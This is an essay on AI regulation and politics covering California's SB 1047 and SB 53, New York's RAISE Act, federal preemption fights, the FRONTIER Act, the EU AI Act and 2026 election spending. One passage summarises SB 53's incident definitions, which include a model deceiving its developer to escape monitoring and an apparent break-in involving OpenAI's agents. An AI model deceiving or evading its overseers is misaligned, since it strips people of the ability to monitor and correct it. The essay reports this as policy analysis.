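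But a charity would still have to find people willing to talk to it. The participants earned about £12 an hour, so each 14-minute conversation cost roughly £2.80 in their pay alone. At that rate, a million conversations would cost £2.8 million (under $4 million). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending more than that on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026. If the effect were the same as in the experiment, opinion would be about two points higher ten months later. The effect would probably be smaller, because people who sign up for surveys may be easier to engage than the average voter. So AI may reduce the advantage of having money to hire skilled persuaders, while leaving the advantage of having money to buy attention, as election advertisers do.

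In each of these experiments, participants heard from only one persuader, and nobody argued the other side later. If both sides of a dispute used equally good AI, their effects might largely cancel, and the side that reached more people would win. Alternatively, the side that was right might do better once voters had heard both. To test the second possibility, researchers would need to give the same participants an AI for each side of a question with a known answer.

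Deliberation experiments also leave out industry campaigns. Organisers balance the briefing material and keep lobbyists out of the room, but in France the industry campaign started after the citizens had finished deliberating. Researchers could imitate such a campaign by letting a group agree on a rule for AI companies, showing half its members the industry's advertisements against it, and counting how many in each half changed their minds. That experiment would still leave out the legislators and officials whom companies lobby directly.

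## Observed law-making on AI in the United States, the European Union and Britain

Lobbyists took no part in the deliberation experiments, but they lobbied hard over SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes that California's legislature passed in August 2024. Since then, several American states, the United States Congress and the European Union have tried to write rules for frontier AI despite objections from some AI companies. Most of the surviving American rules require developers to disclose what they are doing, and legislators dropped most of the provisions that would have kept dangerous models off the market.

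### SB 1047 and the veto

According to the official summary reprinted in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a very large model and to make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state attorney general, and let employees take their concerns to the authorities. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

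Legislators softened the bill before passing it. An earlier version would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division. The final version replaced this with an ordinary statement to the attorney general and dropped the division, though it kept a board to approve changes to which models the law covered. Legislators did make one provision stricter, moving the start of outside audits to 2026 from the 2028 date proposed by a California Assembly committee.

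OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms still opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Elon Musk supported the bill. The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI*. The Chamber of Commerce urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto it, and he did so on 29 September 2024.

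In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it would hold large models to strict standards even for trivial uses. But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

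His later conduct fits the first of these reasons poorly. Exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, Wiener's next bill, which also covers only models above a threshold of computing power. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, so it does no more to cover smaller developers than SB 1047 did. It differed mainly in requiring much less of the companies.

Newsom could reply that he used the year to get the evidence he said was missing. He set up an expert working group, and its report guided the new bill. A badly chosen threshold also does less damage in a disclosure law than in one that can block a release. But he began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In Callander's terms, the industry had coverage in the state whose governor had to decide, and nobody outside his office knows how much that influenced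 his decision.

Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, protested the veto in a press release titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Supporters' polls found large majorities for the bill, but most Californians polled had probably never heard of it before the pollster described it, and their answers depended on the description. A governor could veto such a bill without expecting to lose many votes, whereas the companies would certainly remember if he signed it.

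### What survived in SB 53

Two sponsors of SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode, also sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed the bill a few days earlier. The table compares the two bills, using the bill summaries and the analysis in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

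| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down | No duties tied to the start of training |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
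| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, its developer could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation of SB 1047. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

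SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does in response. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for violating its framework or lying about it, but not for writing a weak framework or openly replacing a strong one with a weaker one.

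The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow the reporting duty is. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, count only if they kill or injure someone. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. As far as is known, the break-in hurt nobody, so the loss-of-control clause did not cover OpenAI's agents. Lawyers could argue about whether the deception clause did.

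SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. Officials can read these summaries and the reports of individual incidents, but voters and journalists cannot. From 2027, however, the state will publish an anonymised annual report.

### New York and the other states

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original version would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

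Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and added a state office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two governors had now removed a ban on releasing dangerous models from bills in about fifteen months, and both had many technology or finance jobs to protect.

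Illinois has since joined them with SB 315, which the sponsors of a federal bill described below list alongside SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a frontier-safety statute. California's SB 813, as first introduced, instead resembled Ball's proposal for private oversight.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's main complaint was that the law would add to a patchwork of state rules, an argument the industry had already made to Congress.

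### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by a single vote. It contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta wanted national rules to replace state ones, and since Congress had passed hardly any, the ban would have left very little regulation in place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

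Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. Child-safety groups, labour unions and the head of Anthropic also opposed it. Leicht, in *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI safety, calls this alliance almost impossibly broad because it united people from the Democratic mainstream and the populist right. Few of them cared mainly about catastrophe, and they shared only the wish to keep their own state laws.

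The contest over the ban was close, although the final vote was lopsided. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main author, on a five-year version with exceptions. She withdrew from the deal a day later, which left the ban without enough votes. Most of its supporters, including Cruz, then voted to remove it. The contest over the car-safety law of 1966 may also have been close.

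The music industry, a large employer in Nashville, also had a stake in the vote. Blackburn had worried that the ban would cancel a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. The vote therefore does not clearly pass the check for rival interests. The campaigners also had an easier task than passing a law. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that most lobbying fights leave policy unchanged, and this time the companies were seeking the change.

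### Preemption without a statute

The companies got some of what they wanted without winning in the Senate. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money. The White House published a framework for legislation in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's.

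None of these is a statute. The United States Constitution puts federal law above state law, but only Congress can pass a federal statute. A president can order federal lawyers to sue a state, but a court decides whether to strike down the state's law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued since the order that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

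Political pressure can work even where an order has no legal force. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with added protection for children who use chatbots, and a House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state senate majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill could not be fixed. The bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a June primary and plans to reintroduce it.

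Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take care that their systems did not discriminate. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, and so did the Justice Department. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that this removed important safety and testing duties. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but they cannot fully explain it, because Polis had asked for revisions on the day he signed the original act.

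### The FRONTIER Act

Industry also sought a bargain in Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call. In return it offered federal safety rules modelled on the most ambitious state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the block on state laws.

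In July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would sort developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending on AI:

- *All frontier developers* would publish a report with each new model and tell the federal government about safety incidents.
- *Large ones*, which spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
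- *Very large ones*, which spend at least $10 billion, would also hire a federally licensed body to judge continuously whether their precautions are good enough.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 100-day breach could cost $100 million, as much as the first violation of SB 1047 in the earlier example. The bill would also revive a power that California and New York had given up, by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 90 days at a time after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

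Two parts of the bill favour the companies more than these penalties suggest. First, the licensed bodies would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As with climate change, that judgment depends on a guess about a rare disaster, and the developer would pay the body that makes it. The sponsors evidently saw the danger, because the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether these bodies stay independent of the industry. Second, the emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds, so the government could no longer improvise as it did against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026.

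Obernolte's part in the bill is one of the better signs that opinion in Congress has moved. In April 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he called licences for frontier AI the wrong path and said his colleagues were becoming more realistic about AI's dangers. Two years later he backed a bill that would let an official suspend a model, though he still did not propose licences for models and asked for preemption in exchange. A co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, compared the situation to a "four-alarm fire" in a statement from Obernolte's office.

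Many safety campaigners opposed the bill because of its section on state laws, which would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep control over matters such as protections for children and how schools and employers use AI.

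### Whether to take the deal

Leicht argued that leading safety groups made a mistake in June by rejecting the draft outright, since it offered real gains in safety. One of them even ran advertisements against Trahan. He thinks they rejected it because they expected public worry about AI to keep improving the terms on offer, and because they had joined an alliance against preemption whose other members, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

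Events since then favour the campaigners, though only on paper. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned the clause into "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one does. Suppose Congress gave companies ten days to report an incident, while one state allowed three and another thirty. Ordinary preemption would replace both state deadlines with the federal one, whereas floor preemption would replace only the thirty-day deadline.

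According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

She will need Republican votes whatever she writes. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where it takes 60 votes to end debate on most bills, and about 259 in the House, short of the 290 needed to override a veto. If no compromise passes, Leicht's worry will look more justified, because the campaigners will have turned down a weaker law and ended up without one. He conceded, though, that the June draft was probably never going to pass.

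As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state laws on frontier AI. The September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act still in committee, and if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January, its sponsors must reintroduce it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on 1 December, where Matt Schruers of CCIA asked for one consistent national standard and Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

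CCIA's economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. There is better evidence for the patchwork of state laws. By the same analysis, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. But a federal floor, which lets states protect people more, would leave part of the patchwork in place, and someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state law that made companies publish every security flaw at once might inform the public better but also help hackers.

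### The European Union's fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI rather than the models behind them, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. OpenAI argued to European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. After ChatGPT appeared that November, the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of large models.

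France, Germany and Italy tried to remove those duties in November 2023, when the negotiations were nearly over. They circulated a paper proposing codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no penalties at first. France was home to Mistral, which Cédric O was representing, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. Both governments argued that strict rules would stop Europe from producing a rival to the American companies. Stigler described this kind of argument, although here the smaller firms wanted to escape regulation, while the largest expected to live with it.

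The Parliament held out, and the negotiators reached a compromise in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the businesses that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the basic duties, which suited Mistral, but not from the duties on systemic risk.

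Less than three months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was also investing in it. Some members of the Parliament felt misled, since the company had stood for European independence during the negotiations. France had used a good deal of influence on the company's behalf.

The practical effect of the duties depends on a **code of practice**, which spells out how a developer can show that it complies. Independent experts wrote it with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the law and prove its compliance some other way.

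Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models, fine them and order a model off the European market. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

These powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short a time to judge them. The Commission opened a formal case against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and took two years to issue its first fine, of €120 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The United States government has objected loudly when Europe has fined American companies, and an AI company facing a penalty would surely ask for its support.

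The European Union has already delayed the older half of its AI Act, the rules on high-risk uses. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and in 2026 the Union moved the main ones from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. Officials could point to a practical reason, because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. But the companies largely got the delay they had asked for, two years after the act became law and before most of its duties on them had begun.

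### Britain's missing bill

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up a public institute that tests frontier models. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the intention in July 2024. It has not introduced a bill, and an official update on AI in September 2026 did not list one.

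Campaigners have had some success with individual legislators. ControlAI, a group that warns of the danger of superintelligence, briefs them one at a time and asks for their public support. It reports that more than 100 British lawmakers have backed its call for binding rules. Few of them had reason to expect money or votes in return, so many were probably persuaded by its arguments.

Signing a statement takes little effort, however. If they all sat at Westminster, 100 signatories would make up about 7% of the two houses of Parliament. Abolitionists asked candidates for a similar pledge before the 1832 election, and those who gave it and won held between a fifth and a third of the Commons. Even they had to put slavery ahead of their parties' other business. Lawmakers who agree with ControlAI can easily keep voting with a government that has other plans.

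The government's motives are less clear than its record. It wants American companies to build data centres in Britain and does not want a quarrel with a White House that dislikes regulation. It has also said it wants to avoid rules that soon go out of date. Any of these would explain why ministers have not presented a bill, even if no company blocked it. Bachrach and Baratz had this kind of case in mind.

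### The four checks applied to three laws

| Check | California's SB 53 | Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | The EU's duties on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-organised interest opposed it | In part. Trade groups resisted, but Anthropic endorsed it | Yes, and xAI sued | Yes while negotiators were writing it, less so afterwards |
| It binds and someone enforces it | It binds, with small fines | It never took effect | It binds, with large fines, but enforcement began in August 2026 |
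| No rival interest explains it | Probably passes | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| It lasted | Since 2025, with preemption a threat | No, Colorado replaced it within two years | So far, though the same act's high-risk duties slipped |

Developers that already published safety frameworks lost little from SB 53 and may have gained a little when their competitors had to do the same, but the groups that sponsored the bill wanted it for other reasons. In Europe the rival interests were more substantial. Authors and publishers wanted the copyright duties, and businesses that build on large models wanted the developers to bear more of the burden. Neither group had much need for tests of systemic risk, so of all the duties in the AI Act, those look most like a victory for an idea.

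None of the three laws passes every check. Colorado's act met the stiffest resistance and did not survive it, while SB 53 survived after its sponsors had removed most of what the companies disliked. Three laws are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that campaigners have so far had to give up provisions that companies opposed in order to get a law that lasts.

### Laws that companies support

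A sceptic would say that SB 53 proves nothing about the power of ideas, because companies support only laws that demand little of them. The legislature itself provided evidence for this when it found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks as a best practice. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had suspected that large companies want exactly this kind of law. Leicht argues more broadly in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that most early attempts at safety laws failed because developers wanted to release products quickly and governments wanted to beat other countries.

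Defenders of SB 53 can answer that a legal duty matters most when a company no longer wants to keep its promise. A developer under pressure from a competitor could quietly drop a voluntary test, but SB 53 would require it to announce the change and give a reason. The legislature also found that some developers were not reporting enough, and the law is a greater burden on them than on the companies that supported it.

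Timing also weakens the sceptic's case. Companies accepted SB 53 after they had fought SB 1047 and could see that some law would probably pass. DuPont likewise endorsed limits on CFCs only once regulation was likely, and those limits later became much stricter. If the threat of a harsher law led companies to accept SB 53, the people who campaigned for the harsher law deserve some of the credit, even though their bill failed.

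AI regulators still lack the measurements and ready substitutes that helped governments tighten limits on CFCs. A weak law can also use up public interest in a subject, and legislators who voted for it may feel they have done their part.

The new version of the FRONTIER Act may show which side is right. The July version offered the industry relief from stricter state laws in exchange for audits and the risk of an emergency order. Trahan's outline keeps the audits and withdraws most of the relief. Her office quoted nine organisations praising the July bill, and CCIA was not among them. A developer that backs the new version would be accepting audits with much less relief in return, while one that backed only the old version would have shown that its support depended on the relief.

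## Opinion surveys and the 2026 United States elections

In polls that ask quite different questions, most Americans say they want the government to regulate AI. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) reports that 80% of adults told Gallup in September 2025 that they wanted the government to keep AI safety and data-security rules in place even if that meant slower development. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 58% worry the government will not go far enough in regulating AI.

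Gallup's question is better than most because it mentions that rules could slow AI development. But few respondents would notice the slowdown, and fewer might have agreed if the question had mentioned jobs or China. Support for "rules" also doesn't show whether people want the law to ban the release of a dangerous model or only require its developer to publish a report, the choice legislators in California and New York were fighting over.

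ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about specific dangers of AI in October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, though Americans split evenly on whether it was good for them personally.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
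| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| Economic inequality rises | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Extinction ranked last, although a third of the country still thought it a high risk. It was also the lowest concern in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Campaigners who worry mainly about extinction therefore have public support for regulation in general, but much less support for their reason for wanting it.

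Richer voters view AI more favourably. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,001 registered voters, with a margin of error of three points. It found that 43% had a favourable view of AI, compared with 54% in households with incomes of $100,000 or more. Liking AI is not the same as wanting lighter rules for it, but if richer voters also want lighter rules, the dispute between Gilens and Enns would matter for AI.

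### How much the issue counted on 3 November

Voters can want stricter AI rules and still vote on other issues. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reports that 3% of voters in an October 2026 NBC News poll named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

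The exit polls seem to contradict this. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin).

NBC's October poll made people choose one issue, though, while its exit poll let them give a high rating to as many as they liked. About nine in ten voters also told CBS News (2026) that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. If 56 of every 100 voters cared most about prices and blamed data centres for part of their electricity bill, all 56 could call data centres a major factor while naming prices as their top issue.

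Some polls may not have let voters choose AI as an issue. In CNN's exit poll, as The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports it, the shares for six issues, from the economy to crime, add up to exactly 100%, so AI was probably not on the list.

None of these questions shows whether the issue changed anyone's vote. How Republicans voted is better evidence. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so party mattered more to most of them. Someone who objects to a noisy data centre nearby may also have no opinion on whether OpenAI should hire an outside auditor.

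### The networks and their money

The largest industry group in the election was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 and wanted a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

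Its advertisements often avoided AI altogether. One of its committees spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won his nomination. A victory like this may give the industry an ally, but it is not evidence that the industry persuaded voters of anything about AI.

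On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's gift on elections. The condition matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic's gift pays for public education, the group can spend other donors' money on campaigning.

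The nonprofit does not name its donors. Carson has said they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group, started in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Flint was one of Leading the Future's candidates.

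Published totals for this money differ widely, partly because some count pledges and others count payments. Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that its network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It had earlier claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, according to HR NEWS. Some of the rest may have been pledges, and some may have gone to affiliates such as Build American AI, a nonprofit that can run issue ads without disclosing its donors.

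A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $54 million or more and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million, for a total of more than $117 million. Stan cites the writer Molly White's tracker, which puts the AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Five days before the election, Sledge published a count based on commission records that found $50.7 million in the primaries alone.

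These figures can all be roughly right. A count of only congressional races would leave out, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. It would probably also leave out staff, polling and advertisements that name no candidate. The $79 million better measures the spending candidates faced, and the $117 million is closer to what the donors paid for.

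Even the larger sum is modest by 2026 standards. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races through its own committees, separate from both networks.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first big target. Bores was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He finished second in June 2026.

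This was the industry's clearest success, but it is weak evidence about what money can do. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much, and nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent anything. The industry's money may have kept the author of an AI law out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The defeat could still have helped the super PACs if it frightened other candidates. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought one of their main aims was to send other candidates a message, since one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law.

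Later events suggest the message backfired. After the primary, OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the group's named funders, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

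### South Carolina

Donald Trump picked Darline Graham as the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a state he had won by 18 points in 2024. As her position weakened, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support her in the final weeks before the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), though NDTV Profit reported $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and promised to protect children online. Andrews won, and will be the first Democrat to represent the state in the Senate in more than two decades.

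Carson took Graham's defeat as proof that "being pro-data center can't help you", but it may show only that $4.8 million can't rescue a Republican in a terrible year for the party. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Republicans, spent more than $558 million, and its candidates lost all five of its top races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The donors also gave because Graham was already in trouble, so her defeat is weak evidence of how their money affected her vote.

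### Why the win records mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) won, although news organisations had not yet called two of the races when NDTV Profit published the count. Candidates backed by Public First won 10 of 17 races (59%).

The first record looks better mainly because the network supported many candidates who were likely to win anyway. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats and had a 95% chance of winning, while the other eight had a 50% chance. About 42 would win without the network's help. The split and the odds are hypothetical, but Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections.

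Safe seats can have competitive primaries, and Leading the Future spent heavily on them, though it often backed the favourite. In Louisiana and Oklahoma, it supported Senate candidates who were already ahead and had Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Stan cites a Fortune count of the closest general election races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost.

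Winning candidates backed by the network do not always support its donors' positions. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, which the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of the network's money, called for federal guardrails. But the network also supported Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and members like him may matter more to the donors than the overall tally.

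The network also needs fewer allies than its opponents. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes. Baumgartner's study of lobbying found a similar advantage for defenders of existing policy.

### Opposition to data centres

AI's opponents did best where voters decided an issue directly. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only required site approval or changed zoning.

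Some candidates changed their positions on data centres before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter" of AI development, but in 2026 he promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, and still lost. According to Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, the Democrat David Crowley won in Wisconsin after dropping his opposition to a moratorium, which he did when his Republican opponent took a stricter position and attacked him.

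Electricity bills may not have been the main reason for opposition to data centres, although the magazine *Reason* describes them as voters' primary concern. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that when researchers asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 why they opposed local data centres, in their own words, only 10% mentioned the cost of utilities. Environmental harm came first at 28%, followed by quality-of-life concerns such as noise at 15%, and distrust of AI and its makers at 13%.

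The categories are rough, since someone worried about water could fall under the environment or under bills. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmentalists who joined forces over drought and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, people feared that a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI would use up scarce water. These concerns mostly reflect people's own interests in their land, quiet and money.

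Attitudes to AI still seem to affect how much of this people will put up with, and a town might accept noise from a hospital that it would not accept from a data centre. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI would help society were more open to a data centre nearby. Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When he explained that they help run services like Netflix, participants answered that those services already worked fine.

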